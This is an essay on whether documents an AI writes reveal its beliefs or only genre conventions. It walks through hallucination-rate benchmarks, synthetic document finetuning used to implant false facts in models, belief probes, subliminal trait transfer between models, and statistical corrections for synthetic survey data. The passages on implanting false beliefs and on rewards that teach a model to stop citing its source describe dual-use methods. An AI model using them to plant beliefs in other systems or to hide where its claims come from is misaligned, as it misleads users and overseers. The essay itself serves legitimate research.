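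Unlike this model, modern assistants can learn to express uncertainty in post-training. But the documents they write still follow conventions. If an assistant writes a railway report saying that the opening date is "subject to final safety checks", it may include the phrase because announcements usually contain one like it, regardless of how sure it is of the date.

Token probabilities can mislead for similar reasons. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) show formally that a reader who sees only a finished text, and lacks the resources to check it, can't reliably tell a well-founded answer from a plausible invention. They found that token uncertainty did better, correctly ranking a random pair of one right and one wrong answer about 76% of the time. But for citations, token uncertainty was lower for invented references than for real ones.

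### Guessing when declining is allowed

Current assistants can say that they don't know, but some do so much more often than others. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions that lets models decline to answer. The firm defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines. This rate measures how often the model guesses instead of declining, not how often it is wrong overall.

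OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had a guessing rate of 60%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). GPT-6.1 Sol, released a week later in September 2026, answered more questions correctly but still had a guessing rate of 54%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) cites fewer hallucinations as one reason for the Google model's higher overall score.

A model that knows very little may still rarely guess. On the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, has the lowest guessing rate, at 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 67%.

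Suppose two models each answer 67 of 100 questions correctly. One guesses on 54% of the remaining 33 and gives about 18 wrong answers, while the other guesses on only 6% and gives about two. The models know the same amount, but 79% of the first model's answers are true, compared with 97% of the second's. How often a claim appears in sampled text therefore depends on how often the model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

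### Documents that have to say something

Sampled answers are more likely to track what a model knows when the prompt is a factual question, because the question has one correct answer and the model can often decline to give it. To write a complete news report, however, the model has to supply a date, a cause for any delay and probably a quotation from an official, whether or not it knows any of them.

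Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,000 times why a particular rail line opened late. The model declines to answer 800 times, gives signalling faults as the cause 150 times and gives a contractor's bankruptcy 50 times. The researcher then requests 1,000 news reports about the same delay, and every report includes a cause. If the model adds signalling faults in half of the 800 cases where it would have declined, because news reports often mention them, they appear as the cause in 55% of the reports, compared with 15% of the direct answers. Most of those reports would contain a guess that the model wouldn't have made if it could have declined.

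Long texts are also harder to group by meaning. Farquhar and colleagues applied their method to GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. If they had resampled the next sentence, the model might have written about the person's family in one run and career in another, which would show uncertainty about the order of the facts rather than the facts themselves. So they split each biography into individual claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. Semantic entropy then detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true. But the method compares answers to short questions, which are no longer subject to the conventions of a biography.

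Even with perfect semantic calibration, the railway reports wouldn't measure what the model believes. The mechanism Nakkiran and colleagues describe makes a model match the text that usually follows a prompt. After a trivia question, that text is usually the right answer, so matching it brings the model's confidence in line with its accuracy. After a request for a news report, that text is whatever newspapers print, so the same mechanism would probably push the share of late openings toward the share in newspapers rather than the model's credence.

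## Which tests can separate knowledge from style?

If changing what the model knows while keeping the prompt fixed changes the share of late openings, the share depends on that knowledge. Changing the kind of document while keeping the knowledge fixed tests whether the share also depends on style. It can depend on both. For example, the model may exaggerate delays when it writes news reports, but the share of late openings in those reports may still vary with what it believes about delays.

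Researchers can change the kind of document with a new prompt, but changing the knowledge is harder because they usually don't know what a model believes about a railway to begin with. They can use controls, which are cases where they know the right result in advance. A positive control contains the effect a test should find, so a test that misses it is too weak. If a test finds the effect in a negative control, which lacks it, the test is detecting something else. For the railway, the positive control is a model trained to hold a chosen belief, and the simplest negative control is a railway line that doesn't exist.

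### Giving a model a known belief

Synthetic document finetuning trains a model on texts that assume a chosen fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to implant false facts and then measured how deeply the model believed them. Their method has three steps:

1. Describe, in several paragraphs, a world in which the fact is true, including its background and consequences.
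2. Have a language model propose types of document, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks, then write and revise many documents of each type.
3. Mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train the model to predict them, as in pretraining.

The web pages and a tag in front of each synthetic document keep the model from mentioning the fact in answers to unrelated questions. Without them, the training affects what the model tends to write about as well as what it treats as true.

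Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The facts fell into four groups:

| Group | Example of an implanted falsehood |
|---|---|
| After the training data ended | Indonesia dropped its bid to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Before the training data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
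| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

They compared this training with two other methods. One was the most convincing of 20 system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation. The other was AlphaEdit, which alters selected weights directly.

Some tests give the model tasks that depend on a fact the question doesn't mention. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Training on documents and putting the facts in the system prompt both led models to use the implanted facts in such tasks, though less reliably for egregiously false ones. The model-editing method AlphaEdit mostly failed to get models to use them.

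The two methods that had worked, prompting and training on documents, gave different results when the researchers challenged the models. They told models that they had just been finetuned on something false, asked them to find the errors in a text containing the implanted fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the fact, while models trained on documents mostly kept it unless it was egregiously false. A version of Qwen3-32B with implanted beliefs kept them about as often after 1,200 tokens of reasoning as after none.

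A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A belief can appear in one kind of text and not in another, even when researchers know exactly how it got into the model.

Slocum and colleagues also trained truth probes on general knowledge, and these classified most facts implanted by either documents or prompts as true. They trained a stricter probe to separate 20 implanted falsehoods from true statements using any pattern in the internal numbers of a smaller Llama model, and always tested it on a subject left out of its training. This probe detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all those dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated before. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the researchers suspect that the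 probe relied on this difference, so the model may still believe the falsehoods the probe detected.

A claim about a railway that hasn't opened yet belongs to the group of falsehoods that were easiest to implant. High scores in this group mean less, because the model often agreed with the falsehoods before they were implanted. The researchers had picked surprising real events and implanted the claim that they never happened, which seemed plausible to a model that had never read about them.

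### Keeping style fixed while knowledge changes

If researchers apply this method to the railway by training a model on thousands of news articles about a late opening, the model may learn only to write such articles. To test whether news reports reveal beliefs, they should therefore leave news out of the training documents and implant the fact through textbooks, letters and timetables. The smart oven results suggest that this could work, since writing code is very different from the documents used in that training.

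An even better test would switch a belief on and off without retraining. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried this. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of facts, putting each document's fact in a special tag before it. They then put a new fact in the tag and tested whether the model treated it as its own knowledge. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact without citing the tag or the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning.

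On simple questions about new facts, the untrained model met this standard 9% of the time. Training on 100 facts raised the rate to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%. With such a model, a researcher could replace one fact about the railway in the prompt without changing the weights or the rest of the prompt.

The method is weaker than separate training for each fact in ways that matter for the railway. The model gave up the fact more easily when a user disputed it. It also did worse on events after its training data ended, because it tended to attribute them to the prompt. After training, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of the facts, but it usually cited the prompt when it did, and acted without citing it at most 20% of the time.

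### Belief or playing along?

Some researchers complain that the usual measures can't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is pretending to. A model told to pretend that honey spoils quickly can answer every simple question about honey accordingly. Slocum and colleagues' results partly support the complaint. Their prompted models did well on the indirect tasks, and ordinary probes registered their pretense as belief, but the models abandoned the claims when challenged. Prompting therefore serves as a negative control for belief measures, which only some of them pass.

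Nobody tells an ordinary model to pretend, so it is reasonable to think that it usually answers direct questions based on what it takes to be true. This reasoning doesn't apply to news reports, where the prompt calls for the model to play along.

A stricter test would make acting on the false claim conflict with something else the model was trained to do, such as protecting the user from harm. A model that believed bleach was a safe sports drink should recommend it to a thirsty user, while one that was only pretending might refuse. But models sometimes produce harmful text in role-play too, so a harmful answer wouldn't prove that the model believed the claim.

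Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs of disbelief inside the model by counting words such as "false" and "mistaken" in the output of a Jacobian lens, a tool that shows which words the numbers in a network's middle layers make more likely. In the original model, these words appeared much more often when the tag contained a false fact than when there was no fact to consider. In the trained model, they appeared about as rarely with a false fact in the tag as with a true one. This is evidence against the trained model privately rejecting the claim, although it could also play along without representing any such words.

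Sutradhar and Roger also trained a version with a reward for using the fact without citing the prompt. Its scores rose, and on some tests it matched models trained on a single fact. But they warn that this training may have taught the model to stop mentioning the tag without making it believe the fact more. Similarly, in the railway example, if a developer rewarded a model for writing "late" as often as its stated probability implied, a match between the frequency and the probability would no longer be evidence that the reports express a belief.

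### Railways that don't exist

Suppose a researcher invents 200 railway lines with the same country, length and budget as a real one, and asks a language model for five news reports about each. The model can't have any knowledge specific to these invented lines. If 65% of the reports about them describe a late opening, compared with 70% for the real line, then knowledge specific to the real line raises the share by only about five percentage points.

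The remaining 65% could still come from either style or belief. The model may believe that most railways open late, and it could reasonably apply that belief to an invented line too. This negative control rules out knowledge of a particular line as the explanation, but not beliefs about railways in general.

The control also works only if the model doesn't mistake an invented line for a real one. Sutradhar and Roger used a test that could check this. They asked the model whether an entity was real or fictional and recorded the probability that it would continue with "real". Their score is the average probability for 24 real entities minus the average for 24 fictional ones, including an imaginary mineral and an imaginary river. The score is 1 if the model separates the two groups perfectly and 0 if it doesn't separate them at all.

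Finetuning on documents about a single false fact destroyed much of this ability, while the version given facts in its prompt kept most of it. The positive control can therefore make the negative one unreliable, because a model trained to believe one false thing about a railway may more readily accept that other railways exist. A researcher who wants both controls should repeat this check after the training.

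### Other genres and other languages

If late openings were about as common in the model's planning memos and letters as in its news reports, that would be evidence against news conventions as the cause. The evidence is weaker if the genres are written alike, and post-training may have given them all the same house style, which could produce the similar shares by itself. A researcher should therefore include a genre whose conventions discourage mentioning delays, such as the operator's brochures. If late openings were as common there as in the news reports, the result would be hard to explain by style.

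Disagreement is easier to find but harder to interpret. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) describes models finetuned on liberal or conservative conversations. The finetuning affected their answers less as questions moved further from the training topics, though it still influenced a separate task that measured gender bias. By analogy, a belief about the railway might appear only faintly in a short story because the story is so unlike the texts the model learned it from. A small effect in fiction therefore wouldn't prove that the model had no belief.

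Translating the prompt changes the writing conventions but not the question. If 70% of the sampled news reports describe a delay in English and 45% do in Japanese, the reason may be that newspapers in the two countries cover delays differently. But the model may also have been trained on different facts in the two languages, especially about a local line, so translation doesn't hold knowledge completely fixed. Asking the model for the probability of a delay in both languages would help. If the answer is 40% in each, the difference between the reports probably comes from the conventions.

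### Challenge and neighbouring questions

A model that gives the same answer in every run may still change it when the prompt contradicts it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 factual questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading material to the prompt, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

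They propose checking whether the model also knows related facts. Someone who knows which mathematician held a post, and also knows that person's career, is less likely to confuse them with a colleague. For a target question and m neighbouring questions, the score is

S = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m),

where p₀ is how often the model answers the target correctly and the other terms are the same for its neighbours. If the model always gets the target right and gets four neighbours right 90%, 80%, 90% and 50% of the time, S is about 0.75. Counting answers to the target alone would give a perfect score.

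Xu and colleagues built 2,000 such sets, with about eight neighbours each. They then tested questions that Qwen3 had answered with perfect consistency, adding one piece of misleading material that suggested other agents disagreed. Accuracy fell by 17.6 percentage points on the questions in the top 35% by this score and by 28.8 points on those in the bottom 35%. For a version trained to reason, the losses were 11.3 and 22.6 points. The score therefore contains information that repeated sampling misses, but even high-scoring answers remained vulnerable to misleading material.

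Asking Qwen3 to reconsider its answer reduced the larger loss from 28.8 to 16.0 points. Having models reason before answering reduced losses less reliably and sometimes increased them.

For the railway, neighbouring questions might be about the contractor, the state of the signalling or the operator's record on earlier lines. If the model writes "late" in 70% of reports but can't answer any of these questions, the 70% probably reflects little specific knowledge. The score requires correct answers, and Xu and colleagues restricted it to facts that don't change over time, so it can measure what the model knows about the line but not its credence about when the line will open.

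Resistance to challenge is also an imperfect sign of belief. If several informed colleagues say that the signalling has passed its tests, a sensible forecaster should become less confident of a delay. A model that never changes its answer may just have a stubborn style. Testers should therefore challenge the model in two ways, once with evidence and once with insistence alone. If the answer reflects a belief, it should change more in response to the evidence.

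### Later events and internal readings

A researcher could sample reports from a model about several hundred future railways, wait for the lines to open, and check whether those with the most reports of a late opening did open late more often. Lu's forecasting study similarly scored direct answers and scripted stories against later events, but it used the probability stated in each story instead of counting how many stories predicted each outcome.

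Comparing the shares with later events shows whether they carry information about the world, but not whether they match the model's credences. A model trained to believe, wrongly, that a line will be late could express that belief faithfully in every report and still score terribly. Another model could learn from newspapers which railways attract stories of delay and predict well without any consistent belief about the openings. The test also requires outcomes the model hasn't read about, which means waiting or using a model with older training data.

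Internal probes measure the model's credence more directly. Suppose a probe gives "the line will open late" the same reading, 0.4, whether the model is writing a news report or a story, but the line opens late in 70% of the reports and 50% of the stories. That difference would then be more likely to come from style than from credence.

Using a probe to separate knowledge from style assumes that the probe measures belief. The probe should meet the four conditions proposed by Herrmann and Levinstein. Implanted facts are a good way to test it, because a useful probe's reading should change when researchers change the belief. The ordinary and strict probes of Slocum and colleagues disagreed about many implanted facts, so a researcher's conclusion could depend on which one they used. A probe that finds hidden knowledge shows what the model knows, but not that the documents reveal it.

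### Training a second model on the documents

If documents carry knowledge, another model should be able to learn it from them. A researcher could train a fresh model on the 1,000 railway reports and then ask it directly how likely the line is to open late. Models can learn facts this way through synthetic document finetuning. Sutradhar and Roger, for example, used documents written by a Claude model to teach facts to models from other families.

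But the second model can learn only what the documents contain. Suppose the first model had a credence of 40% but wrote "late" in 70% of its reports because of news conventions. If the second model gives a probability of 70%, it has learned the frequency in the reports, and its answer doesn't reveal the original 40%.

Text can also pass on a trait that a human reader wouldn't find in it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a teacher model instructed to love cats generates sequences of numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything but numbers and train a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats.

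If the student can pick up a preference from numbers, a change in the second railway model wouldn't prove that the reports' visible claims caused it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a low-compute form of finetuning that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices. The size of their shared dimension, called the rank, limits how complex the correction can be. In Qwen2.5-7B, the preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. The preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

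The result also depended on whether the system prompt in the test matched the one used in training. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers when the system prompts matched, but in only about 13% when the test had no system prompt.

These results reduce the worry about hidden transmission in the railway test but don't remove it. Both Slocum's group and Sutradhar and Roger used LoRA in their finetuning experiments. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI models. Nief and colleagues couldn't test their explanation on those models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it finetunes them.

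A researcher can check for a hidden channel by deleting every sentence about the opening date and training another copy on what remains. If this copy also assigns a higher probability to a delay, something other than the stated dates caused the change, perhaps details about faulty signals or a hidden pattern. Paraphrasing the reports with a different model before training should disrupt hidden patterns while preserving the details.

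### A crossed design for the railway

An invented experiment shows how changing knowledge and style together can separate their effects. A researcher makes two versions of the same model by implanting different facts:

- Fact A: the contractor that was installing the line's signals has gone bankrupt.
- Fact B: the signals passed their final tests ahead of schedule.

None of the training documents is a news report or short story, and none gives an opening date, so the model has to infer how the fact affects the opening. Each version then writes news reports and stories about the line. The researcher uses 20 wordings for each genre and collects 50 documents per wording from each version, for 4,000 in all.

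| Share of documents with a late opening | Fact A | Fact B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| News reports | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Short stories | 55% | 45% | 10 points |

Changing the fact moves the share by 50 points in news but only 10 in fiction. In this example, news reports show much more of what the model knows about the line, though the percentages in either genre may not match how strongly the model believes it.

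Genre mainly changes how strongly the knowledge shows. Switching from fiction to news raises the share by 25 points under fact A and lowers it by 15 points under fact B. Averaging across the two facts would hide this, because the averages are close, at 55% in news and 50% in fiction.

The design also helps with a problem that more sampling couldn't solve. In the earlier simplification, a fraction w of the documents follows the credence c and the rest follows the genre, which alone would produce a share g. One share can't determine three unknowns. But suppose the two versions, asked directly, state probabilities of 90% and 10%, and other tests support these as their credences. For the news reports,

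0.80 = 0.9w + (1 − w)g and 0.30 = 0.1w + (1 − w)g.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.50 = 0.8w, so w is 0.625 and g is about 0.63. For the stories, w is 0.125 and g is 0.50. If the original model, without either fact, writes "late" in 70% of its news reports, its credence under the same equation is about 74%.

That estimate is only as good as the simplification behind it. Two equations with two unknowns often have a solution even if they don't describe how the model works, so the researcher should test them on a third version of the model with a different credence. If that credence is 50%, the equation predicts a late share of 55% in news. A result far from 55% would mean that the simplification is wrong or that the finetuning changed the model's style as well as its belief.

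Both versions should receive the same 20 wordings. Suppose the shares vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the earlier example. If each version received different wordings, the margin of error for the difference would be about ten points, so the effect in fiction could be due to chance. If both received the same wordings, and each wording raised or lowered their shares equally, the margin would be about four points. In practice the margin would probably fall between the two, because some wordings will bring out the knowledge more than others.

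These margins come from one pair of facts, with one training run for each. A different pair, or a different set of training documents for the same pair, might have a much smaller effect. In the subliminal learning experiments, the choice of training data mattered much more than the randomness of training. To draw conclusions about news reports in general, a researcher would need many pairs of facts, and preferably several sets of documents for each.

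### What researchers have already done

Researchers have carried out most parts of this design separately. Slocum and colleagues changed what a model believed and tested it on many tasks, but they judged whether answers fitted the implanted fact and didn't compare how often news reports and stories expressed it. Pham and Cunningham, and later Lu, compared fiction with direct questions without changing the model's knowledge. Haase and colleagues ran many prompts many times, but they measured creativity. None of these studies implants opposing facts and then counts the resulting claims across genres and wordings, so none reports effects that can be compared with the 50-point and 10-point ones.

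Sutradhar and Roger did combine changes of fact with changes of document type, but they varied the documents that the model read, whereas the railway question concerns the documents that it writes. They put the fact in the tag as a single sentence, a news article or a policy document. Before the reward training, Qwen3-8B acted on the fact without citing its source 77% of the time for sentences and about 40% of the time for documents. After the training, the rate was at least 69% in every format.

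## What statistical conclusions can generated text support?

A thousand railway reports generated from one prompt support a precise statement about what the model writes for that prompt, but any other conclusion needs information that isn't in the reports.

| Conclusion | What it needs besides the reports |
|---|---|
| The model writes "late" in about 70% of reports for this prompt | Independent runs, unchanged weights and settings, consistent coding |
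| It writes "late" in about 70% of reports for news prompts in general | Many wordings, because of the design effect |
| Its credence in a late opening is about 40% | A measured relation between its credence and the share of late reports |
| About 40% of such lines open late | Records of comparable lines |

### A cheaper estimate of the same share

Counting reports wastes some of what the network computes, because the count records which word the software drew but not how probable the word was. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, propose recording the probability instead. In each run they find the first token that settles which option the model has chosen. If P(j) is the probability of option j at that point, the "model belief" in j is

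b(j) = P(j) / (sum of P over all the options).

If "late" has a probability of 0.48, "punctually" has 0.12, and the remaining 0.40 is spread over words that indicate neither, then b for "late" is 0.48/(0.48 + 0.12), or 0.8. The researcher averages b over the runs.

This average estimates the same quantity as the count. Let c be 1 if a run says "late" and 0 if it doesn't, and let G be the text before the deciding token. Given G, the model chooses "late" with probability b, so the expected value of c is b. Averaging over every possible G gives

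E[b] = E[c] = p,

where p is the long-run share of late reports. The variance of c has two parts:

Var(c) = Var(b) + E[b(1 − b)].

The last term can't be negative, so b never varies more than c does. They vary equally only if b is always 0 or 1. Suppose b is 0.6 in half the railway runs and 0.8 in the other half. The variance of b is then 0.01, compared with 0.21 for c, so measuring b in 48 runs would be as precise as counting 1,000 reports.

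Sun and Zhang tested this by asking GPT-4o to choose between two brands of diapers or neither. They tried 16 prices for one brand and ran each prompt 1,000 times. The variance averaged 0.0046 for b and 0.1109 for the choices, a 24-fold difference. They also estimated how strongly price affected the choice. Getting within 10% of the full-sample estimate with 95% confidence took 5 runs per price using b and 93 using the choices. Getting within 5% took 16 and 383 runs, so using b required about one-twentieth of the computation.

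The proof requires a temperature of 1 because other temperatures change the text that leads up to the deciding token. Models that reason before answering are hard to measure this way because the company may hide the reasoning, and the reasoning may go through several options before reaching a choice.

The method could help much less with news reports. If the opening paragraph nearly settles the outcome before the deciding word, b might be 0.99 in most runs and 0.01 in the rest. With an average of 0.7, its variance would be 0.20, only slightly below the 0.21 for counting. The method would still help with rare claims, as Sun and Zhang suggest. For example, a flooded tunnel might never appear in 50 reports but have a small, measurable probability in each.

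None of this shows that b is a belief in the sense this report asks about. Sun and Zhang use the word for the model's estimate of how likely each possible next token is, and they judged accuracy against the model's own choices. Since b averages to exactly p, it also reflects every effect of news conventions and post-training on p.

### The analyst's expectations in the data

Researchers rarely keep the first prompt they try. *Foundation Priors* (Misra, 2025) describes a loop in which an analyst generates a sample, compares it with what they expected and revises the prompt until the output looks right. For example, an analyst generating ice-cream sales figures for Chicago would expect higher sales in summer and might reject output that didn't show them. Similarly, a planner who expects railways to open late might rewrite a prompt that produced 30% late openings and keep one that produced 70%.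 The 70% would then partly reflect the planner's own opinion.

One objection is that survey designers also make subjective choices and run pilot studies. Misra accepts this but considers prompt revision worse, because the analyst keeps rejecting data that don't fit. This practice resembles p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one gives a significant result. The comparison is fair when analysts adjust the prompt after seeing the result they care about, but much less so when they fix twenty wordings in advance and report all of them.

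Misra's remedy is to treat generated text as part of the analyst's prior opinion instead of as observations. Let θ be the share of comparable railways that open late, and π(θ) the analyst's opinion about θ before generating anything. The foundation prior is proportional to

π(θ) × L(D | θ)^λ,

where L(D | θ) is the probability of the generated data D if θ is the true share. The trust parameter λ sets how much each generated report counts. At 0 the analyst ignores the reports, and at 1 each report counts as much as a real opening. With N reports, the prior has the strength of λ × N real observations.

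Suppose the analyst considers all values of θ equally likely at first and generates 1,000 reports, 700 of them late. The analyst then finds records of 10 comparable lines, 3 of which opened late. The combined estimate is

(1 + 700λ + 3) / (2 + 1,000λ + 10).

| Trust λ | Real openings the reports count as | Estimated share of late openings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 66% |
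| 1 | 1,000 | 70% |

If the analyst keeps λ at 0.01 but generates 100,000 reports with the same share of delays, the estimate returns to 70%. The analyst therefore has to lower λ as the sample grows, or fix the product λ × N. Nafar and colleagues did the latter when they set how many observations a model's estimate counts as.

Generating more data costs almost nothing, so analysts can make the standard error as small as they like. Misra therefore calls standard errors from such data "meaningless". This is right for θ, but standard errors can still be meaningful for p.

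Misra suggests averaging over prompts that different people would write, choosing a low λ when those prompts disagree, and calibrating λ with real data. In the example, the chance that exactly 3 of 10 lines opened late is 9% if the analyst ignores the reports and 4% if λ is 0.01, so the records support ignoring the reports. If 6 of the 10 had opened late, the chances would have been 9% and 17%, and the records would have supported giving the reports some weight. Ten lines are too few to settle the choice of λ, but without any records the analyst would have to choose it by judgment alone.

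### Correcting the model with a human sample

Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, point out that synthetic samples can't support conclusions about a real distribution unless an assumption or real data links the two. The most direct kind of real data is a small sample measured by people.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, distinguish two uses that need different safeguards. For prediction, the outcomes used to test the model must not overlap with its training data. For estimation, where the model's measurements are used in a later analysis, the researcher needs a validation sample in which people have measured the same thing.

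In an invented example, a model reads 10,000 real newspaper reports about railway openings and codes 60% of them as late. People check 400 of these reports and code 52% as late, while the model coded 61% of the same 400 as late. The model's figure is nine points too high on the checked reports, so the corrected figure for the whole collection is 60% minus nine points, or 51%. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls this estimated error a "rectifier" and stresses that the correction is valid even if the model is biased.

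How much precision the correction adds still depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose the model's nine-point error comes from wrongly coding 12% of the checked reports as late and missing a delay in another 3%. The 400 human codes alone would give a margin of error of 4.9 points. Combining them with the model's codes would reduce it to 3.8 points, about the same as if people had coded 660 reports.

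Ludwig and colleagues apply the same reasoning to simulated people, who can amplify a small human sample but can't fully replace it. They also show that, without validation, changing the model or the wording of the prompt can change the size, sign and statistical significance of estimates, as it did in applications to finance and political economy.

*Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (Byun, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to texts that the model writes itself. The method starts with a large collection of real texts, a few of which people have labelled. The model labels every text, then writes a new one based on each and labels that too. The method uses the texts with human labels to measure whether errors in the synthetic data correlate with chance variation in the real data. If they do, the much larger synthetic collection helps remove some of that variation. If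 they are unrelated, the method gives the synthetic data no weight once the sample is large.

Byun and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on four questions, including whether hedging makes online requests seem more polite, using two kinds of regression for each. Their method had the lowest mean squared error in all eight comparisons and cut it by more than half when there were few human labels. Adding the generated texts gave better results than using the model only as a labeller. But estimates from the model's output alone were "greatly biased", and Byun and colleagues warn that their method's guarantees may fail when the human sample is extremely small.

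The 1,000 railway reports can't be used this way because none is paired with a real report. A researcher could instead collect real newspaper articles and have the model write a matching article for each. The corrected result would describe newspaper articles, so drawing conclusions about railways would still require knowing how often newspapers report on late lines and on punctual ones.

Deciding how many people to ask each question is also difficult. A model might predict well who would pay four dollars more for an oat-milk latte and poorly who wants to ban gas stoves. The survey firm needs to know the model's accuracy on each question to divide its budget between them, but that depends on how human and model answers vary together, which nobody can observe until people have answered. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) calls this a cold-start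 problem.

### Learning the error from earlier questions

Tan and Zrnic propose a method for new questions that nobody has answered. They start with the usual interval from the synthetic data and widen it by the model's errors on earlier questions. The method requires the new question to be exchangeable with the earlier ones.

Suppose a planner wants to estimate the share of buildings that will open late in a new national building programme. The model writes "late" in 70% of its generated reports, with a sampling margin of three points. The planner also generates reports about 19 earlier programmes whose true shares are known, and the second-largest error is 25 points. If the new programme is exchangeable with the earlier ones, its error has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than that. Extending the sampling margin by 25 points on each side gives an interval from 42% to 98%, which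 contains the true share with a probability of at least 85% (allowing 5% for sampling and 10% for the model's error). The full method can also shift the interval, for example downward if the model exaggerated delays in nearly every earlier programme.

Tan and Zrnic tested the method on ratings of social groups and political parties in the American National Election Studies, using 33 tasks from the previous survey as the reference. The usual synthetic intervals were narrow and missed the true averages, but the corrected intervals contained them 85% of the time, as intended.

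In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) also learn from earlier questions, but they choose the number of simulated answers instead. If 40% of people say yes and the model says yes 60% of the time, a small simulation produces a wide interval that may include 40%, but adding answers narrows the interval around 60% until it excludes 40%. The researchers look for the largest simulation whose intervals still cover the human averages on most of the earlier questions.

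They interpret the result as the number of real people whose answers would be as informative as the model's. If the model contained a fixed group of real people and each run returned one member's answer, a million runs would give the group's average very precisely but reveal no more about the whole population than that group could. This resembles the effective sample size for prompts, except that the limit comes from the difference between the model and people.

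On 385 questions about social and political opinions in the United States, GPT-4o did best of eight models, and its answers were about as informative as those of 58 people. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models had to imitate students, no model matched much more than 20 people. On a yes-or-no question, 58 people give a margin of error of about 13 percentage points and 20 people give about 22. Generating more answers from the model does not shrink these margins. The figures of 58 and 20 may be too high, because Huang and colleagues used a cautious formula whose wide intervals let larger simulations pass the test than the ordinary formula would.

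Huang and colleagues limit the size of the simulation because the random error in a small one widens the interval to allow for bias. Tan and Zrnic instead estimate the bias separately, so they recommend generating as much data as possible. Their approach seems better when the model errs in a consistent direction, because a small simulation still leaves the interval centred on the wrong value.

Both work only if old questions are a fair guide to new ones. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns) suggests that they often aren't. Its simulated respondents came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on voting for Congress, but the error reached 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The study comes from Verasight, a survey company with a commercial interest in human respondents, but the pattern is plausible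 because people also write more about the questions that are polled often. A correction learned from those questions would then be too small for obscure ones.

Errors can also differ within a single product. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* cites a study of laptops in which GPT-3.5's estimates of what people would pay for storage and memory were 64% to 90% of the human figures. The paper therefore asks analysts to decide separately for each target whether to trust, correct or abandon synthetic data.

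### A few real respondents

A simpler way to judge synthetic data is to find how many real people are needed to estimate a survey's results more accurately. Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025), in *Synthetic social data*, compared six models with the World Values Survey on 15 questions about economic views and well-being in Argentina, China, the United Kingdom and the United States. They described people of different ages, classes, education levels and sexes to the models, then averaged the answers. They then drew small groups of real respondents at random and checked whether each group's average or the synthetic average was closer to the full survey's.

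| Real respondents | How often their average was closer than the synthetic one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% |
| 2 | 60.8% |
| 16 | Over 86% |
| 128 | 97.6% |

The synthetic average was thus slightly better than one person's answer and worse than the average of two. Ivetta and colleagues also found that 85 of 90 model averages differed significantly from the human ones. This result is less informative, because a large survey makes even trivial differences statistically significant.

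These results are less favourable to the models than the figure of 58 people for GPT-4o, but the two studies aren't directly comparable because they used different models, countries and questions. Huang and colleagues also measured how well intervals cover the human average, while the GPT-4o study tested which of two averages was closer. Both studies found that a modest human sample can be more informative than an unlimited synthetic one.

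### The case for cheap estimates

Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, makes a more optimistic argument. Suppose a researcher wants to predict a numerical answer and measures the error by its squared distance from the truth. The best prediction for any group is then the group's average. If a model predicts a value that misses this average by ε, its expected squared error for one person is

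v + ε²,

where v is the variance of people's answers. No method can remove v. Yang proves that, under certain conditions, a model's error approaches this sum as its training data grow, so a model with little bias predicts almost as well as possible.

The result holds only if the training data represent the population, the prompt clearly identifies the group, and researchers calibrate the model on human answers. It covers averages of numerical answers, not the spread of opinion. Yang excludes new kinds of experiment with no counterpart in the training data, safety-critical uses, and research into why people behave as they do.

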